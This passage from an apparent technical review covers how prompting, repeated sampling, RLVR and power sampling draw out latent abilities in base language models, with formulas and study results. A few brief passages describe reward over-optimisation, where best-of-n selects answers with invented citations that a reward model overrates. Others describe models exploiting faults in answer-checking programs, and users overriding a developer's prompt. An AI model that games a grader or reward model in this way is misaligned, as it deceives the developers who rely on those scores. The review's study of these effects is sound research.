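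Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. On the first turn, the two methods performed similarly for Mistral with up to about 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match it. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though both methods used only single exchanges as examples. A few good examples therefore work about as well in a prompt as in training, as long as the conversation is short.

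### Base models in 2025 and 2026

In newer comparisons, base models do better on some tasks and instruction-tuned models on others. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which a model must list every correct answer to a factual query from memory. Their base model scored 0.6836 when completing text, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. They gave the base model examples from the training data, drew 64 to 256 outputs and kept the answers that recurred. The two models were used through different interfaces, but Khalil and Mourad attribute the tuned model's lower score to its weights.

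Base models also predict what people will do better than their post-trained versions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), they won almost every direct comparison, and the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that every base model except Qwen3 0.6B beat its tuned counterpart on medical calculations when given one worked example.

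Tuned models do better on some other tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 examples each for detecting illicit promotion, and the tuned version did better in all three families, partly because it kept more closely to the required output. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of how traits are distributed in real populations, no base model beat its tuned version overall. Tuning raised the scores on some tasks from zero. The base models may have scored zero on these tasks because they lacked the knowledge or because their answers were in an unusable form.

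Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the studies measured the model's output. Khalil and Mourad pooled many samples, and the study of human behaviour scored probabilities, so neither needed a single well-formed answer. Classification tasks do need one, and instruction tuning trains models to give it.

The definition of a base model has also become less clear. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on the outputs of other language models. When a short prompt makes such a model act like a polite assistant, the model may be drawing on text that a preference-trained model wrote.

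### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the labels in few-shot examples matter. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Then they replaced every label with a random choice from the possible labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models usually still did much better than with no examples.

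Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. That fits a theory by Xie and colleagues, who treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept.

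Randomly labelled examples provide a useful test of elicitation because their labels contain no information about which input deserves which label. Any improvement in accuracy must therefore draw on what the model already had. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 models in a forum post about unsupervised elicitation. In one task, the model judged whether solutions to GSM8K maths problems were correct. The test set paired each right solution with a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Zero-shot accuracy was barely higher, but four randomly labelled examples raised it by about 10 points, to roughly 61%. The zero-shot score alone would have understated the model's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

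Correct labels still improved accuracy, to about 68% with 16 examples. On comparisons of assistant answers from the Alpaca dataset, a single randomly labelled example came within one point of correctly labelled ones. But examples with random labels did worse than no examples when the task was to guess an author's gender. Shrivastava and colleagues found that using the model's own predictions as labels could close much of the remaining gap.

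Mismatched examples hurt performance considerably when answers are open-ended. Zhao and colleagues rotated URIAL's answers so that each followed the wrong question, and the first-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.95 to 5.69. With six examples, it fell from 7.81 to 2.13, below the 6.25 that the model scored with no examples. Task location can explain this too, because a prompt in which every reply ignores its question is evidence that the next reply will do the same. When given only the answers, the model scored 6.83.

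*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the insensitivity to labels reported by Min and colleagues did not hold in every experimental setting. Random labels are also a weak test of whether models can learn from examples, since they offer no rule to learn. A better test is to flip the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". A model that learns from these examples should reverse its answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could do this to some extent, while small ones kept to the labels' usual meaning. GPT-3 models' accuracy on the true labels fell to chance but not below it.

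*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, which needs only the inputs and the set of labels, from task learning, which needs inputs paired with their correct labels. The two may rely on different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to distinct attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

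Later results conflict on whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot. It reports that no prediction matched both the true label and the inverted one, but no prediction could, because the two labels always differ on a two-way task. The better evidence is that predictions matched the inverted labels only 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sentiment datasets, about what guessing would give. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion parameters did learn flipped labels on some tasks. Fine-tuning seems to teach flipped labels more reliably. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did very poorly on a navigation puzzle with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped, and that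 fine-tuning did significantly better.

Prompting therefore works well for eliciting a task the model has already learned, but it is much less reliable for changing how the model interprets that task. If developers want judgements made by a different standard from the model's default, a few examples may not be enough.

### When a low score measures the prompt

Very small changes to a prompt can hide an ability. Given "The capital of France is", a Llama model continues with "Paris". With a space added at the end, it continues with "1300KM from Spain". The Llama tokenizer usually combines a word and the space before it into one token, so a separate space token is rarely followed by a word in the training text. Numbers are an exception, so the model predicts one.

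Shrivastava and colleagues found such a space in the prompts that Wen and colleagues had used to evaluate unsupervised elicitation. Removing it improved zero-shot accuracy slightly, and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot score of about 75%, while Wen and colleagues had reported 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues think formatting may explain part of the difference. If a badly formatted prompt lowers the baseline, any method compared with it will seem to elicit more than it does.

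Formatting and the number of examples also affect performance. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed their models' scores on a word-prediction test far more than the assistant prompt did. Adding examples can help or hurt. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that the performance of Llama 3.3 70B dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more. In the medical calculation study, few-shot examples raised Qwen3 8B's pass@20 from 52% to 72% but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 62% to 46%. A low score with one prompt is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Before crediting a more elaborate method with revealing a latent ability, researchers should try several prompts, choose the best one on separate data, and report its score as the baseline.

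### Using a prompt in place of training

Context length used to be the tightest limit. In *In-Context Alignment* (2023), retrieved examples could take up 3,000 tokens of Llama 2's context, which left 1,000 for the response. Llama 3.1 8B can fit more than 200 examples, but the plateau at 30 suggests that the extra room doesn't help much with open-ended chat.

A URIAL prompt adds about a thousand tokens to every query. Because the prompt never changes, software can process it once and reuse the stored activations. Retrieved examples differ from one query to the next, so they must be processed each time. Context distillation removes the prompt from later queries, but it requires training.

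Prompting strongly affects whether a base model refuses harmful requests, at least direct ones. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with a bare template and 4.29 with URIAL. A longer version of URIAL with eight examples reached 4.97, close to the RLHF-trained model's 5.00, although the scores for helpfulness and depth fell. Tuning can make a model refuse too often. Lin and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B Chat declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

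A developer's prompt is harder to rely on against a determined user, because the user's text enters the same context and the base model treats both as evidence about the document. In the worksheet example, a user could cancel the developer's examples by adding material that points as strongly towards a different kind of page. Training might make a model more resistant, but the evidence is mixed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) notes that instruction tuning made models less able to follow flipped labels, which suggests that examples in the prompt influence a tuned model less. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the attention heads that carry a stated wrong opinion into the answer already exist in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and that the strongest of them have more than twice the effect after tuning.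 Anyone who has the base model's weights can also leave the prompt out.

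## Drawing many samples, and what they show about reinforcement learning

A model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on another attempt, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Drawing many answers to one prompt can reveal, without further training, abilities that a single answer may not show. Researchers also use repeated sampling to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

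### Measuring coverage with pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is the expected share of problems the model solves within k attempts, also called coverage.

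Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Using c/n in place of p would give an estimate that is too low on average. The unbiased estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 0.53. Plugging in c/n would give 0.49.

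### Choosing among the samples

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if 99 of 100 answers are wrong. To benefit from the one correct answer, a user needs a selector, meaning a way to pick it out from the rest.

When answers can be checked automatically, a program can select among them, for instance by running unit tests on code. If the program never makes a mistake, the user's success rate equals the model's coverage. When correct answers are rare, even a small error rate matters. If 2% of answers are correct and the program accepts all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. On maths benchmarks, the program usually compares the final answer with a stored solution, which works for training and testing but not for a problem that nobody has solved.

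Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples, so it needs neither a checker nor labels. If the model reaches the right number 30% of the time and scatters its other answers widely, a vote over many samples will almost always be correct. But if the right number appears 2% of the time and one particular wrong number 40% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return the wrong number. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, would still be 87% at 100 samples. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

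Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can train this reward model on the same human comparisons they would use for RLHF, then skip the reinforcement learning and leave the language model's weights unchanged. Best-of-n can therefore replace the optimisation step of RLHF, but it still depends on the human judgements.

Selection changes the distribution of answers that users see, and the size of the change is easy to calculate. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score below it. A sampled answer of rank u wins if the other n−1 samples all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples can be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of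 this factor over the winning answers:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16 and about 4.55 at n = 256. It is an upper bound, because the divergence may be smaller when answers can tie. Best-of-n also never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was before, or 16 times for best-of-16.

Drawing more samples can eventually make the chosen answers worse, because choosing the highest score also selects for answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 200 contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. Best-of-n would then choose one of them 8% of the time at n = 16 and 99% of the time at n = 1,000. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality people care about falls. Reinforcement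 learning can go further than best-of-n because it has no fixed limit on how much likelier it can make an answer. A small n or a strong KL penalty limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

Training against a faulty checking program carries a similar risk, even without human preferences. The model can exploit a fault only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in such programs, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting such errors even after researchers had primed it to do so.

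### Base models against their RLVR-trained versions

In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers, and developers train the model on the results so that it needs fewer attempts later. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

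In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR. If training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should solve more problems than the original however many attempts each gets.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other teams had already trained versions of these models with RLVR, starting directly from the base model. The base models received the same prompts as the trained versions, with no worked examples. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Yue and colleagues also tested two coding models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter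 model that solves maths problems with images. The starting models for coding and visual reasoning had already had some post-training.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models trained for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also lost their lead as k increased.

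To see how the curves can cross, suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 55 percentage points. By the 18th attempt, the base model has higher coverage, and by the 100th it has solved nearly every problem.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of coding problems for which the paper lists individual results, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. The base model also assigned high probabilities, token by token, to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two AIME problems.

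Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek R1 had higher coverage than the base model along the whole curve. Pass@k can therefore detect added ability, at least when the ability comes from a teacher. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely. If so, the base model's own probabilities may be enough to get a similar effect without training, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) attempts.

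The cost in coverage depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
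| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and reduced coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and reduced coverage by more than 4. When the team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three ended with 0.1 to 0.6 points more coverage than the base model on the held-out problems. The claim that trained models fall behind the base model is therefore better supported for long runs than for short ones.

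Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still had less coverage than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty did not help either. Pass@1 stayed about the same, and pass@128 fell well below that of the model trained without the penalty.

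### Lucky guesses and noisy estimates

A model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so making 1,024 uniformly random guesses for each problem, the largest number of attempts in the study, would produce the correct answer at least once for about 64% of the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning. The base model then had valid solutions to 5 of the 6 hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to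 4 of 6. These samples are very small. Coding is better evidence because a wrong program will rarely pass all its unit tests by luck.

The standard for judging a solution valid can also be lenient. The paper presents one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. In that solution, the model sums 195, 367, 562 and 900 to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but a reader who required correct arithmetic would have rejected the solution.

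Pass@k estimates are also noisiest at the largest values of k. Yue and colleagues drew only as many samples as the largest k they plotted. At that k, the estimator gives a problem 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky sample can raise the score on a 30-problem test by 3.3 percentage points. This noise affects both models and cannot explain a crossing that recurs across so many benchmarks, but it makes small differences in coverage hard to interpret.

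### Whether coverage has to fall

When every answer in a group fails, the model learns nothing about correctness from GRPO, because all the rewards equal the average and all the advantages are therefore zero. With 8 answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives no signal 92% of the times it appears, so the model learns little from the problems on which it most needs to improve.

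In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the falling curves to continued training on problems that the model already solves. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its coverage, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most, and this change can spread to other problems. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

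Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in total coverage can hide new abilities. They followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256, even if it has learned nothing.

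Their intervention is harder to attribute to chance. They trained only on problems where all 8 sampled answers had failed, using an algorithm that penalises wrong answers even when the whole group fails. Coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The sampled answers included no correct solutions, so the updates could only make those mistakes less likely and leave more probability for other answers. The checker identified the wrong answers, but the right ones must have come from the model. It is therefore reasonable to call this elicitation, even though the base model had not shown the ability in 256 attempts.

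Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved and skips those it already solves often. They compared it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that treats all problems alike:

| Benchmark | Base model: pass@256 | REINFORCE: pass@256 | BBG: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
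| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also raised pass@1 on all four, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. The results show that a model can become more reliable without losing coverage. They are weaker evidence that its coverage grew, since the only large gain at k = 256 amounts to three AIME problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis in a study of 3,000 prompts. RLVR did the most harm on problems that the base model rarely solved, and the proposed remedy keeps the base model's distribution on those problems and sharpens it elsewhere.

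Another approach is to draw more answers during training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ProRL, a method that runs reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. With 16 answers per problem, ProRL's gains had levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and further training worsened the model's maths performance. When they drew 512 answers per problem instead, performance began to rise again. They argue that a training step makes the correct answers it has sampled more likely but may make correct answers it has missed less likely. A correct answer with a 1% probability is absent from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. They conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from how developers run it. But they improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that the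 original base model lacked the ability.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger gain. They tested five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of which had already had some post-training. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the models also trained on the teacher's solutions, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. But there were so few solutions that they may have only shown the models how to use skills the models already had. If so, 256 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a latent ability.

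*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making a model better at the small steps that make up long solutions. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 21% of the time. Though the base model could already do every step, drawing more samples would not have been a practical way to get the whole solution. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the training clearly helps a user who needs the problem solved.

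Evidence from inside the models is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning helps them make better use of steps they can already perform. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Other representations may still change, since the conclusion covers only this kind of error.

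### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model can already do, an uninformative reward might sometimes be enough. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. As with randomly labelled examples in a prompt, the improvement had to come from abilities the model already had.

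Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which never restrains it because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping can make the model drift towards whatever it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs. The share of its answers that do this rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers are more often correct than its others. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same spurious rewards.

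Researchers still dispute this explanation. The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, random rewards elicit a latent memory of the test. Other work covered by the synthesis finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

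Low starting scores may also account for part of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and find discrepancies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. GRPO with correct rewards added 13.0 points, less than half of the 29.1 that Shao and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in other ways too, but much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from the model learning where to put its answer.

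Random rewards may still be useful for testing what a model can do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 with such rewards to see how well each could perform without feedback on correctness. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of random tokens, and adding a short instruction to solve a maths problem changed the results sharply. Even when the reward carries no information, the prompt and the model's existing tendencies determine which behaviour training reinforces.

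### What carries over to preference training

RLVR uses no human preferences, so none of these experiments measures what preference training adds. Some of the reasoning still applies to RLHF. With an algorithm such as PPO, RLHF also trains the model on answers it samples, so a good answer that almost never appears will almost never be rewarded. A higher score on one attempt is poor evidence of a new ability with either kind of reward. Where a reliable checker exists, developers can improve a model through sampling or RLVR without asking people to compare answers.

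Coverage is much harder to define for the tasks that preference data usually serves, because a letter of condolence, unlike a maths answer, is not simply right or wrong. Checking final answers also does not show which of several acceptable answers people want. Even for tasks with right answers, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct results does not by itself make a model's written reasoning checkable, or ensure that its answer depends on that reasoning. The curves in Yue and colleagues' study are therefore a reason to doubt that RLVR creates much new ability, but not a reason to think preference data is redundant.

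Nearly all the evidence also comes from open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics and code with far less computing power than the leading developers use. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might take a model beyond what its base model can do. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, they point to medals that reasoning models have won in the International Mathematical Olympiad and a major programming contest. These experiments don't measure how often the base models behind those systems would solve the same problems, and outsiders can't sample base models that developers keep private.

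## Sampling from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, sampling answers from the model differently might achieve a similar result without a checker, labels or training. This approach relies only on the model's own probabilities, so it works only where more likely answers are also more often right.

### An early version: chain-of-thought decoding

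Base models tend to answer maths questions immediately, even when they could work through the problem in steps. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, found that the steps often appear if the response starts with a different token. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, takes the ten most probable first tokens and extends each by always choosing the most probable next token. It then keeps the response in which the model is most confident of the final answer. Confidence is measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. For example, if the model gives 0.90 to one number and 0.05 to the next most probable, the gap is 0.85.

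On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the highest-confidence texts contained worked reasoning. Ordinary sampling did not have this effect because its first tokens varied too little.

The software has to find the answer in the text before it can measure confidence. To do this, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes appending "So the answer is" and matching what the model writes next against the text. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that extracting the answer with such a prompt often moves GSM8K scores back towards those of plain decoding. Open-ended questions may have no single answer to find.

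### Raising whole answers to a power

Karan and Du avoid this difficulty by using the probability of the entire text. If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the answer x, their target is

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α, with α > 1

where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. This is the power distribution. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

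Lowering the sampling temperature looks like the same operation, since a temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α. But it renormalises after every token, and the power distribution does so only once, over whole answers. Suppose a model can write four answers, "ab" with probability 0.40 and "ba", "bb" and "bc" with probability 0.20 each, and α = 2. The power distribution squares the probability of each answer and then adds up the answers that share a first token. That gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so 57% of answers start with "a". Low temperature adds first and squares afterwards. The weights are then 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.60² = 0.36, and 69% of answers start with "b". In general,

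power distribution: weight of a token = Σ p(answer)^α

low temperature: weight of a token = (Σ p(answer))^α

where both sums cover every answer that continues from that token. Low temperature commits to the opening with the most probability in total, even if that total is spread over many continuations that are each unlikely. Karan and Du argue that such openings are a common way for reasoning to go wrong.

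The power distribution is also a special case of the optimum for KL-penalised training, which is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, r(x) = log p(x), and β = 1/(α−1), then exp(r(x)/β) equals p(x)^(α−1) and the optimum is proportional to p(x)^α. For example, α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) gives an equivalent derivation. In this idealised sense, power sampling is RLHF with the base model's own log-likelihood replacing the reward model, so human judgement enters only through the model's training text.

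### Drawing from the power distribution

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm that needs only ratios of probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of tokens.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep what comes before that position and generate the rest again, which gives a candidate x′ to replace the current text x.
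4. Accept the candidate with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] · [q(x|x′) / q(x′|x)]). Otherwise keep x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then add the next block.

Here q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The second ratio corrects for the generator proposing some texts more often than others. If the new text came from the base model at its normal temperature, the acceptance probability would simplify to (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1), capped at 1. With α = 4, the algorithm would always accept a more likely candidate, and would accept a candidate half as likely as the current text with probability 1/8. Accepting some less likely candidates lets the algorithm move away from a text that no small change would make more likely. Its samples eventually follow the power distribution, but this may take exponentially many steps.

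Karan and Du set α to 4 and used blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rounds of resampling per block and a limit of 3,072 tokens. For the reasoning tasks, they generated candidates at a temperature of 0.25. On average, the method generates N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rounds, T the length of the answer and B the block size. Their average MATH-500 answer was 679 tokens long, so the method generated about 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) ≈ 8.8 times as many tokens.

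They estimate that this takes roughly as much inference compute as one pass of GRPO training over the same number of problems, with eight answers to each. But a developer trains the model once and has to repeat the sampling for every query. The rounds also have to run one after another. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured waiting times on MATH-500 at 16 to 28 times those of ordinary sampling.

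### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO training on maths problems. Besides MATH-500, they used HumanEval (164 programming problems with unit tests), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 general requests). In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges how often a model's answer beats one from GPT-4 Turbo itself, with an adjustment for length. All scores are percentages:

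| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
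| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 25.2 points, compared with 28.9 for GRPO. Low temperature alone raised it by 19.4 points with almost no extra compute. Sharpening whole answers therefore added another 5.8 points on this model, and 3.0 and 7.8 on the other two. Karan and Du compared values of α on MATH-500 itself, which may have inflated those scores slightly, although accuracy changed little above α = 2.

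Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO was 59.8 points on HumanEval, with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. GRPO had lowered that model's HumanEval score and barely improved its mathematics, so the comparison was with a training run that had largely failed. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so its results provide little evidence of what a base model can do without post-training.

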